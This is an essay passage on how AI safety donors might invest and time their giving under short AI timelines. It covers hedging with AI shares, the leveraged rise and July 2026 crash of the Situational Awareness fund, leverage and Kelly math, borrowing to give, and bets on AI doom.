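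Buying new shares is different because the company receives the money. Halstead's *Is impact investing impactful?* expects investors to have more influence in venture capital and very young companies than in large public markets. Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, says that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money and that Anthropic would have found another investor. A critic replied that the company might have had a harder start if safety donors had refused to invest. Tallinn acknowledged that investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped with early recruitment. A donor who wants only a hedge can avoid this dispute by buying listed shares from other investors.

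Some people object that many investors could each say their own purchase is too small to matter. Roth Tran replies that even all the foundations with the same mission would together own too little of their target companies to change what those companies do. This reply is less reassuring for AI because the future donors include Anthropic's founders and staff, whose decisions to hold or sell could affect the price, even though a small donor's cannot.

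### Conflicts of interest

Owning AI shares can also bias the owner's judgement. A shareholder who would profit from another tenfold rise may find reasons to oppose a pause in AI development, or to believe that timelines are long enough to keep holding the shares. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour and partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans.

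Putting the shares in a donor-advised fund removes most of the personal gain, but not all of the bias. One forum commenter pointed out that many donors would love to give away a billion dollars, and might defend AI companies for the sake of the grants they hope to make. Roth Tran mentions a similar risk inside foundations. Staff whose salaries depend on an endowment full of a harmful company's shares may not try as hard to oppose that company.

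How serious the conflict of interest is depends on the owner's job. A teacher who owns $5,000 of AI stock has little influence over AI policy. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, advises legislators or chooses grants could do far more damage through biased judgement than any hedge would make up for. For them, publicly disclosing the shares is better than hiding them, but selling them is safer.

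Some investments might gain from fast AI progress without giving the owner a stake in AI companies. *Investing in light of AI risk* suggests metals that data centres need, such as copper, silver and gallium. Buying and storing the metal could make building data centres slightly more expensive, while buying shares in mining companies could have the opposite effect, though a small buyer would have almost no effect on construction costs. Metal prices depend on many things besides AI, so these investments are probably weaker hedges than AI shares.

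Donors who hold ordinary index funds still face some of the conflict, because AI developers and their suppliers make up nearly 30% of a popular fund that tracks the S&P 500. Donors who want less exposure can choose funds of European or smaller American companies, though these also hold shares in some AI suppliers.

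## Concentrated and borrowed bets on AI stocks

Some donors buy AI stocks because they expect very high returns, whether or not those returns come when donations do the most good. Under the Metaculus forecast, savings have to earn about 31% a year to justify waiting. An index fund rarely earns that much, but a few well-chosen AI companies might, especially if the donor borrows to buy more shares. The hedge fund Situational Awareness beat 31% by a wide margin until July 2026, when it lost two-thirds of its value in a month.

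### What interest rates imply about AI

Anyone who expects such returns believes that other investors underestimate AI. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that interest rates reflect what investors expect. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon. Either belief should push interest rates up, because borrowers must offer more to attract savings.

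The Ramsey rule gives a rough estimate of how much. In the earlier example, consumption growth of 2% a year gave an interest rate of 5%. If savers expected AI to raise growth to 10%, the rate would be 2% + 1.5 × 10% = 17%. If they instead expected a 5% yearly chance of extinction, δ would rise from 2% to 7% and the rate would be 10%. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish were writing, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid less than 2%. They concluded that markets put little weight on transformative AI arriving within about 30 years, whether it went well or badly. They considered share prices a less reliable guide, because faster growth raises future profits while higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

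The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later looked at US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Traders who expect a catastrophe can't enjoy profits that arrive after it, so they have little reason to correct the price. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may also save more, which lowers interest rates. Share prices since then suggest that investors did underestimate AI. Anthropic's valuation, for example, rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its listing. But a bet that pays off was not necessarily underpriced, and shares that were too cheap in 2025 may be too expensive now.

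### An argument over 50% to 100% a year

Dickens's *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) sets out a schedule for emptying a donor-advised fund. The schedule leaves out investment returns, and Dickens explained in the comments that the usual assumption of 5% a year after inflation would hardly change it. One commenter thought it reasonable to assume returns of 50% to 100% a year, based on the record of hedge funds that bet on AI, including Situational Awareness, but admitted that such funds are hard to get into without being very wealthy.

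The commenter also gave a reason that doesn't depend on past results. Suppose AI, robotics, chips and their suppliers make up 3% of the world's capital today and will make up most of it after an intelligence explosion. Owning those industries would then return about 30 times the investment over a decade, and a skilled investor might do better.

A 30-fold gain over ten years is 41% a year, which is below the commenter's range. It would also require today's owners to keep the whole industry. Companies pay for new factories and data centres partly by selling new shares, which reduces existing shareholders' stake. If new investors ended up owning three-quarters of the industry, today's owners would gain 7.5-fold, or 22% a year. On the other hand, the 30-fold figure doesn't account for the possibility that an intelligence explosion makes the world's total capital much larger.

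Dickens answered that the commenter had to either extrapolate from history, using the long-run market return of about 5%, or explain why stock prices didn't already reflect the commenter's view about AI, since everyone else could also see that AI stocks had done well. Historically, stocks that did especially well for three to five years tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and successful mutual funds tended to fall back to average. Dickens added that AI stocks might still be a good investment, but that most arguments for them were unimpressive.

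Dickens is right that past returns are a poor reason to expect gains of 50% a year. The commenter's second argument is stronger, because someone who thinks AI will automate most work before 2030 expects a future that market prices don't reflect. But that person still has to pick the companies that will profit.

### The rise of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the fund in 2024 after publishing an essay of the same name that predicted very fast AI progress. kiankyars (2026), a blogger who studied the fund's filings, lists Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, among its first backers. According to Fortune (2026), the fund was betting that electricity and computing power would be scarcer than good AI models. It bought shares in companies such as Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. It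 also bet against software companies that it expected AI to replace.

The figures for the fund's returns come from Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026) and from an investor letter described in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. The last column shows what $10,000 invested at the start of each period was worth at the end of September 2026.

| Period | Return | Value of $10,000 on 30 September 2026 |
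|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 67% | $65,300 |
| July to September 2025 | 33% | $39,100 |
| October to December 2025 | 56% | $29,400 |
| January to June 2026 | 439% | $18,900 |
| July to September 2026 | −65% | $3,500 |

Even after the crash, a donor who invested in April 2025 had 6.5 times as much money as they started with. If large funders gave more and a donated dollar therefore did only 27% as much good as in 2025, that donor could still do about 1.8 times as much good as by giving in 2025. A donor who invested in July 2026 had lost nearly two-thirds of their money.

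Over two-thirds of the fund's $45 billion peak came from money that people invested after October 2025. The fund managed $1.5 billion that month, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), and that sum would have grown to about $12.6 billion by the end of June. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that Aschenbrenner was still inviting investors to add money days before the emergency sale.

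Copying the fund's public filings would not have worked well either. US rules require large investors to list certain holdings every quarter, and *Situational Awareness* became one of the most closely watched funds. Its filing for March 2026 showed $13.68 billion, more than twice as much as three months earlier. But *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows that $8.46 billion of this was in put options on chip companies. Put options gain value when share prices fall, and the filings count all options at the value of the shares they cover, which is usually far more than the fund paid. BitcoinMiningStock pointed out that the fund's shares and call options had shrunk slightly, from $5.5 billion to $5.2 billion. The filings also leave out foreign shares, short positions and borrowing.

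### Two weeks in July

*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. In July, investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off, and many of the fund's largest holdings fell by about 30%. The software shares it had bet against rose by a similar amount, according to The Free Press (2026).

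Suppose an investor has $100, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. If the shares fall 15% to $340, the investor's own stake falls from $100 to $40. The lender now has much less protection and demands more money, which is called a margin call. To get back to three borrowed dollars for each of their own, the investor has to sell $180 of shares, more than half of what is left. A 25% fall would wipe out the investor's $100. The fund survived a larger fall in many of its shares, so it had probably borrowed less relative to its whole portfolio, which included private companies.

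The fund was also large enough for its own sales to push prices down. Rival traders worked out what it owned and bet against those shares, expecting it to have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared the result to a bank run in a letter quoted by Sen and Saini (2026) of Reuters. He tried to raise cash by selling private holdings, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, but the deal fell through. Citadel then bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10% below market price. In the example, an investor who sold all $340 of shares at a 10% discount would get $306 and keep $6 after repaying the loan.

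About $10 billion remained. The Free Press puts the loss at about $35 billion, which matches a fall from $45 billion to $10 billion. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, gives a lower estimate of $30 billion, which would be a 67% loss on $45 billion.

Some of the shares recovered soon after the sale. An investor who had bought the same shares without borrowing could have kept them.

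Other investors in AI lost money at the same time. The trading firm Jane Street, which had invested in the fund and directly in AI companies, lost roughly $15 billion in July (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). Part of the loss came from the fund and part from separate bets on Asian shares. If a donor had spread their money between the fund, CoreWeave and a chipmaker, all three investments would have fallen together.

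### The fund and AI shares since July

US regulators subpoenaed banks about the fund's trading in August. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, note that such an inquiry can end without action. By the end of September, the fund had bought listed AI shares again, including a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power.

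AI shares fell sharply in October, and some kept falling in November. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, SharonAI lost 58% in October and another 11% by mid-November. The fund's stake was then worth about $165 million if it had kept all its shares, but nobody outside the fund knows whether it did. Nebius, another computing company, lost 35% in October and later fell more than 16% in a single day after a disappointing forecast. Anthropic's shares did better and were still about 6% above their listing price on 23 November.

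Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that Aschenbrenner made this prediction in a letter to investors dated 24 November. He favours Anthropic and robotics but expects Nvidia to lose value, so even someone who accepts his forecast can lose money by buying the wrong AI company. His fund has stopped borrowing, though it may start again at lower levels, and is not accepting new money for now.

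### Why borrowing can raise the average and lower the median

Suppose a share gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next. An investor who started with $100 ends with $75, even though the average yearly return was zero. If the investor had started each year with a loan equal to their own money, they would have doubled their money in the first year and lost all of it in the second.

This loss from ups and downs grows with the square of the amount invested. A standard formula is

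median growth = r + L(μ − r) − L²σ²/2

Here L is leverage, the value of the shares divided by the investor's own money, so an investor who borrows a dollar for each of their own has an L of 2. μ (mu) is the shares' average return, σ (sigma) is their volatility, and r is the interest rate on the loan. The formula uses continuously compounded rates and applies to an investor who keeps adjusting the loan to hold L constant.

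Suppose AI stocks return 20% a year on average, with a volatility of 50%, and loans cost 5.5%. Without borrowing, median growth is 5.5% + 14.5% − 12.5% = 7.5% a year. At L = 2, median growth falls to 5.5% + 29% − 50% = −15.5%, while average growth, calculated without the last term, rises from 20% to 34.5%. The table shows what happens to $10,000 over four years. At L = 0.6, the investor keeps 40% of the money in a safe asset that also earns 5.5%.

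| Leverage | Average result | Median result | Chance of losing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $17,600 | $14,700 | 26% |
| 1 | $22,300 | $13,500 | 38% |
| 2 | $39,700 | $5,400 | 62% |
| 4 | $127,000 | $43 | 91% |

At high leverage, a few enormous gains account for nearly all of the average outcome. Median growth is highest when L equals (μ − r) ÷ σ², which investors call the Kelly criterion. In this example L is 0.58, so the investor would maximize median growth by borrowing nothing and keeping 42% in the safe asset. After the July crash, the hedge fund manager Cliff Asness told The Free Press, "You never go full Kelly". With a volatility of 50%, even full Kelly would allow an L of 4 only if the shares beat the interest rate by 100 percentage points a year.

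Past examples can make borrowing look much safer than this. In 2025, a forum commenter calculated that someone who had borrowed a dollar at 5.5% for each dollar of their own and bought Nvidia shares in January 2021 would have earned about 120% a year, ending up with roughly 40 times their money. A less carefully chosen mix of Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC would have earned 64% a year, or about ten times their money. The commenter acknowledged that the examples were cherry-picked. Nvidia's shares lost about two-thirds of their value between November 2021 and October 2022. Someone who had bought at that peak with the same loan would have lost everything, because the lender would have sold the shares before they recovered.

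### Whether a donor should care about the average

The median is usually the better guide for money that people spend on themselves, because a second million dollars improves a life less than the first. A small donor, whose gift doesn't run into diminishing returns, has some reason to care about the average instead, because a 25% chance of giving $40,000 does as much expected good as a certain gift of $10,000. If 10,000 donors each borrowed to buy unrelated assets with an L of 2, most would lose money, but together they would end up with about four times as much as they started with.

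But AI safety donors mostly hold related assets. If all 10,000 buy the same shares, the group has the same 62% chance of losing money as each member.

Because the donors' wealth rises and falls together, diminishing returns limit how much risk they should take as a group, even if each of them is small. If a is the exponent for returns to spending from Cook's model, the best leverage for the group is

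(μ − r) ÷ ((1 − a) × σ²)

With Cook's guess of 0.3 for research, the group should keep 83% of its money in AI stocks and not borrow. A small donor does more expected good by buying more AI stocks if the other donors have less than 83% of their wealth in them, and by selling if they have more. The other donors probably have more than 83%, counting the shares that Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged.

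The test depends heavily on the expected return and the exponent. If AI stocks will return an average of 35% a year instead of 20%, the group's best leverage rises to 1.7, and a small donor could justify borrowing. If AI workers make large sums easy to spend, so that the exponent is 0.8, the group's best leverage rises to 2.9 even with a 20% return. A donor who borrows is guessing at the return or the exponent, and has to stay solvent through every fall in price before finding out whether the guess was right.

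### FTX and the groups it funded

Sam Bankman-Fried publicly defended caring about the average outcome. In 2022, Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to keep playing. After ten rounds, the average result is 1.22 times the starting value, but the chance that anything is left is only about 1 in 840.

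FTX collapsed that November. It had lent customers' deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Fraud makes this different from an ordinary investment loss, but charities suffered much of the damage because they relied on one person's concentrated fortune. Aschenbrenner had worked at FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, and left before the collapse.

Months later, groups that the Future Fund had supported were still dealing with lost funding and cancelled projects, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Some also had to give money back. Effective Ventures, a charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, returned about $26.8 million to the bankrupt company, equal to all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

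An investment's average return does not reflect the harm a loss can do to the groups a donor funds. A group that loses a promised grant may have to lay off staff and break a lease, and an equally large unexpected gift the next year would not bring the same people back. A donor who has promised a group $20,000 for next year should keep that amount in cash and take risks only with money that no one has planned to spend.

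## One donor's lifetime budget: giving early and borrowing to give

Michael Dickens, who modelled the whole field's spending in 2021, later faced the same question with personal money. Dickens had put a large sum from a tech start-up job into a donor-advised fund and now earns very little, so the fund may hold most of what Dickens will ever donate. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* works out how fast to give that money away.

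### Dickens's schedule

In the model, money stops mattering at the singularity, Dickens's word for the arrival of transformative AI, and the donor wants to give the same amount every year until then. If the singularity is five years away, the donor gives 20% of the starting sum each year; if it is ten years away, 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, the donor puts half the money into each plan, giving 10% + 5% = 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

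With more than two possible dates, the rule is

share given in year T = sum, over every year t from T onward, of (chance that the singularity comes in year t) ÷ t

Dickens used a median of seven years and tried both a log-normal and a Pareto distribution. The Pareto gives more weight to very late dates and in this case rules out the first three years. Under both, the best plan is to give about 20% of the money in the first year and less each year after that. For example, a log-normal distribution with a 68% chance of arrival between about 3 and 16 years from now gives yearly shares of 20%, 17%, 14%, 10% and 8%. In that case, the donor gives about two-thirds of the money in the first five years and has 12% left after ten. Dickens recommends recalculating before each gift, because each year without a singularity changes the distribution.

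This is much faster than the 5% a year in Dickens's 2021 model when the median was ten years away. Much of the difference arises because leftover money has no value in the new model.

Dickens assumed equal yearly amounts rather than deriving them, because early gifts can compound, late gifts benefit from better information, and a donor may not know which effect is larger. A small donor who trusts their own estimates would do more good by not spreading the money. Spreading it protects against errors in those estimates, but with a 5% return, an 85% chance each year that money still matters and a 10% yearly fall in what a dollar achieves, the log-normal schedule does only about 56% as much good as giving everything at once.

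The model leaves out investment returns, other donors and the possibility of a gradual transition. High returns would favour slower giving. If the transition were gradual, money could still help for some time after AI becomes powerful, which would also favour keeping more for later. Growth in other people's donations favours giving sooner, and one commenter said this significantly influences their own giving.

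Other donors matter less to Dickens than to most people. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns and gets no support from grantmakers. If $40,000 were the 20% the model recommends for a first year, the fund would hold $200,000, but Dickens doesn't state its size. The fund can't pay for political groups, so Dickens considered those separately, with other money.

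### Ten years of a pledge in three

A salaried donor has no large fund to spend down, but can give future years' donations early. In December 2016, Holden Karnofsky gave slightly more than twice his usual yearly amount and planned to skip 2017. According to GiveWell's *Front-loading my personal giving this year* (2016), he expected a new tax law to make donations less deductible and thought that giving opportunities were unlikely to improve. He would have given three years' worth if not for some personal complications, but no more, because too much could change over a longer period.

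Short timelines might justify going further. Suppose a donor earns $80,000 a year and has pledged 10% of it for life. To give ten years of donations in three, they would give $26,700 a year, a third of their income, and then nothing for seven years. They would need an extra $56,000 over the three years, from savings or from spending less. The table shows how much good each plan does, measured in dollars given today.

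| Forecast and yearly change in what a dollar achieves | $8,000 a year for ten years | $26,700 a year for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (15% yearly risk), falls 10% | $31,700 | $62,700 |
| Expert panel (2% yearly risk), no change | $73,200 | $78,400 |
| Expert panel (2% yearly risk), rises 10% | $114,800 | $86,400 |

Giving early does twice as much good if Metaculus is right, but 25% less if the expert panel is right and donors keep learning. The donor would also have nothing budgeted for an emergency in the fifth year, and might not start giving again in the eleventh.

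Giving early also costs the donor investment returns. Suppose the $56,000 comes from savings that earn 5% a year after inflation. Even if the donor saves $8,000 in each of the seven years without gifts, they end up about $17,700 poorer than if they had given steadily.

In the United States, tax savings can cover part of this cost. Donors benefit from deducting gifts only if their total deductions exceed the standard deduction, which *Long term donation bunching* puts at $12,000. A donor with no other deductions would save nothing by giving $8,000 a year, but giving $26,700 a year would exceed the standard deduction by $14,700. At a 22% tax rate, that saves about $9,700 over three years. The standard deduction has risen since, so the saving would now be smaller.

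Jeff Kaufman's household has gone further than this example. According to Kaufman's *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), it had given half its income since 2014, but in 2025 it drew on savings to give 81%, or about $11,900 a month. Like ScienceMon, Kaufman thinks savings will be of little use if AI goes very badly or very well. They would improve his family's lives only if AI turns out not to matter much, which he thinks is becoming unlikely. For 2028, he gives a 55% chance that the world will have changed substantially, made up of 10% for disaster, 10% for a very good outcome and 35% for something strange in between.

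The household's net worth still rose by 18% after inflation because its retirement funds did well. Kaufman now plans to stop paying into those funds and to give away all the other savings by 2028. For a while he gave by taking a 75% pay cut at the nonprofit where he works, but he stopped because he wanted more choice over where the money went. His public list of donations includes $7,000 to a Colorado political campaign in March 2026, which he could not have given through a pay cut.

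### When a loan is worth taking

A donor who has already given their spare savings can give more by borrowing. MacAskill asked in *When should an effective altruist donate*, an early paper on the timing of donations, whether a donor should take out a loan if today's opportunities are good enough. If the donor will repay the loan with money they would otherwise have donated, the one-year rule applies with the interest rate in place of the investment return. The loan is worth taking if the rule's product is below 1.

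At 10% interest, the usual example gives 1.10 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.84, which is below 1, so the donor should borrow. The highest rate worth paying is about 31%. The case for a multi-year loan depends more on the forecast. The next table shows how much good a donor gives up later for each borrowed dollar they donate today, if they repay everything after four years.

| Forecast and yearly change in what a dollar achieves | 10% interest | 20% interest |
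|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, falls 10% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Expert panel, no change | 1.35 | 1.91 |
| Expert panel, rises 10% | 1.98 | 2.80 |

Borrowing does more good than waiting only in the first row. In the second row, giving a pledge early is still slightly better than giving steadily, but interest makes borrowing clearly worse.

The rule also assumes that the donor will repay the loan out of later donations rather than living expenses. Someone who borrows $10,000 at 10% owes $14,600 after four years, nearly two years of the pledge in the earlier example. If they would have donated that money anyway, the loan just moves their giving earlier. If the repayment comes out of their living expenses, they can't discount it by the chance that money stops mattering for AI safety, because the outcome for AI might be settled in 2028 and they might still owe the debt.

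Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that if investors underestimate AI, people who disagree with those investors can borrow cheaply. A fixed rate is best, since interest rates should rise if markets come to expect explosive growth. In *How can I bet on short timelines*, Andy Jones described a loan as a bet on short timelines that pays out immediately, but noted that most lenders will lend at most slightly more than the borrower can put up as security.

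A donor can use shares as security for a loan. Suppose a donor owns $100,000 of shares and borrows $30,000 against them at 10%, and the lender will sell the shares if the debt exceeds 60% of their value. At first, the share price would have to fall 50% to trigger a sale. After two years of unpaid interest, the debt is $36,300 and a 40% fall is enough. Some AI stocks have fallen that far in a month. A donor who can give the shares directly to a charity avoids this risk, the interest and usually the tax on the gains.

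Borrowing makes more sense for someone who will be able to sell soon. An Anthropic employee whose shares are locked up until May could borrow for six months, if the lock-up terms allow it and a lender agrees. At 10% a year, the interest would be about 5% of the loan, while a donation delayed by six months loses about 13% of its value under the usual assumptions.

### Swaps and bets that pay now

A donor swap can also work like a loan. One donor, who doubts that AI will soon be decisive, gives to AI safety now, and the other later gives a larger sum to the first donor's cause. *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines* includes an early version of this idea, in which the author offers influence after the singularity in return for influence before it.

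Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI and thinks humanity is more likely than not to be doomed, has made several such deals. In the first, Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn will pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027 (Grilo 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*). In a similar deal, bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised two payments, each due only if more than a billion people are alive at the time (bruce 2025, *Legal template for conditional gift deed*). The economist Bryan Caplan made a much smaller bet on the same subject (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The last column of the table shows the yearly interest rate, after inflation, that Colbourn pays if the world survives.

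| Other party | Paid at the start | Colbourn owes, adjusted for inflation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo | €10,000 | €20,000 after 2027 | 21% |
| bruce | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% |
| Caplan | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | 19% or more |

Adding 3% inflation raises a cost of 21% to about 25%, so the result under the one-year rule is 1.25 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.96. The deals are barely worth making under the Metaculus forecast, but Colbourn expects AI much sooner. He thought giving PauseAI $10,000 in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027, and he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived.

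Grilo had become sceptical of spending on existential risk and wanted to give more to animal welfare. World stocks have returned about 5% a year after inflation, so investing the money instead of betting it would have given Grilo about 20% more to donate by 2028. A bet that doubled the money was therefore worthwhile if the chance of being paid was at least 60%. Grilo expected to receive 90% of the money on average.

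Several commenters thought Colbourn had made a bad deal. One said he could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and pay back about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks refused to lend to him because his income was small and irregular, regardless of his assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%. Even at 15%, he would owe about €16,700 at the end of 2027, which is less than the bet would cost. But a fall in cryptocurrency prices could have forced him to sell.

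A swap can effectively cost less than its interest rate, because the interest goes to a charity instead of a bank. Grilo plans to give the winnings to The Humane League, which campaigns for farm animals. If a donor in Colbourn's position thinks a euro given to that charity does a quarter as much good as one given to AI safety, paying €20,000 is like losing €15,000. The effective cost is then about 12% a year, close to the cost of the loan.

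These deals mostly depend on trust. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, but lawyers' advice suggested a contract secured on his house would probably not be enforceable. Another option is to lock up the repayment in advance, but one commenter pointed out that a donor who has €20,000 to lock up would do better to give €10,000 of it to PauseAI directly. So the deals mainly help people with future income or property they can't easily sell. bruce published the legal template to make such agreements easier, but did not guarantee that a court would enforce it.

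Colbourn's main motive was to show publicly how seriously he takes the danger. One critic objected that a bet made for publicity is weaker evidence of what people really believe. The publicity may still have been worth more to PauseAI than Colbourn's interest costs, because the bet attracted a long discussion and several offers of further bets.

Other bets on AI pay out too late to fund early work. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets $60,000 from William MacAskill and two others against $240,000 from two sceptics. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, each side would break even on average if MacAskill's side had a 20% chance of winning. A win would give MacAskill money during the kind of rapid change when he expects it to be most useful, but a donor who thinks safety work must happen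 before that change would need the money sooner.

### How much to keep

Caplan has never met anyone convinced of AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, and argues that they would be borrowing if they took their own view seriously. But even someone who sees a 15% chance each year that everyone will die has a 52% chance of being alive to repay a four-year loan. If they have spent the money and lost their job by then, they could go bankrupt.

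If AI timelines are short, the borrower may also lose the salary they need to repay the loan. For example, an office worker who borrows because they expect AI to automate all white-collar work soon is relying on their office job to repay the debt. Giving a pledge early has a similar but smaller risk. If the donor in the earlier example lost their income after three years, they would have given $80,000 when the pledge required only $24,000, and would not have the other $56,000 when they needed it.

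Kaufman replies that a bad future without extinction is the largest risk to his own plan, but that moderately higher savings would probably not help much in it. This is reasonable for his household, which could pay off its mortgage and still have about $1 million. With rent from parts of the house, it would have roughly $100,000 a year before tax. His reasoning is a poor guide for someone with $20,000, who might need all of it during a year without work. In *Considering pledging but haven't*, one person said they had never felt financially secure and wanted savings first, because they would feel foolish if they donated a few thousand dollars and couldn't pay for basic necessities a year later.

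Keeping an emergency fund sacrifices fairly little good, even on short timelines. If a donor keeps $30,000 in a savings account at 4% for a year and then gives it away, the delay loses about as much good as $6,000 given today would do. In return, they can survive a year without pay. They can also leave a well-paid job to work on safety themselves, which may be worth more than the $30,000. Kaufman left a big technology company in 2022 and now works on detecting engineered pandemics. He gives less than he used to, but thinks the change was well worth it because many projects mainly need dedicated people.

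The harm from burnout is harder to estimate. Suppose the donor burns out from giving a third of their income and stops for good after two years. Under the Metaculus forecast, those two years of gifts still do about 1.5 times as much good as ten years of ordinary ones. Under the expert panel's forecast, with no change in what a dollar achieves, they do about 28% less good. These figures count only donations. If the donor also gives up a career in safety research, the lost research could be worth far more than everything they gave.

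Public examples can put pressure on other people. One pledger in the same discussion said that meeting people who gave more than 10% had made giving that much feel normal. A reader of Kaufman's post, whose retirement savings were far smaller, felt slightly anxious and wondered whether to stop trying to donate more. If many donors emptied their savings because of one forecast and it proved wrong, they would all be short of money at once, and the people who had encouraged them would lose credibility. But people who say AI may soon kill everyone while saving for retirement as usual also invite doubt about whether they mean it. Another reader was moved to see someone act on the belief.

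Advice based on a person's circumstances avoids much of the pressure. In *Notes on not taking the GWWC pledge yet*, a Giving What We Can employee writing in a personal capacity thought that how much to save first depends on a person's health, family and how stable their income is. The employee recommended a temporary trial pledge to people who are unsure, and had found it easier to pledge for life because their own family could probably support them if things went badly wrong.
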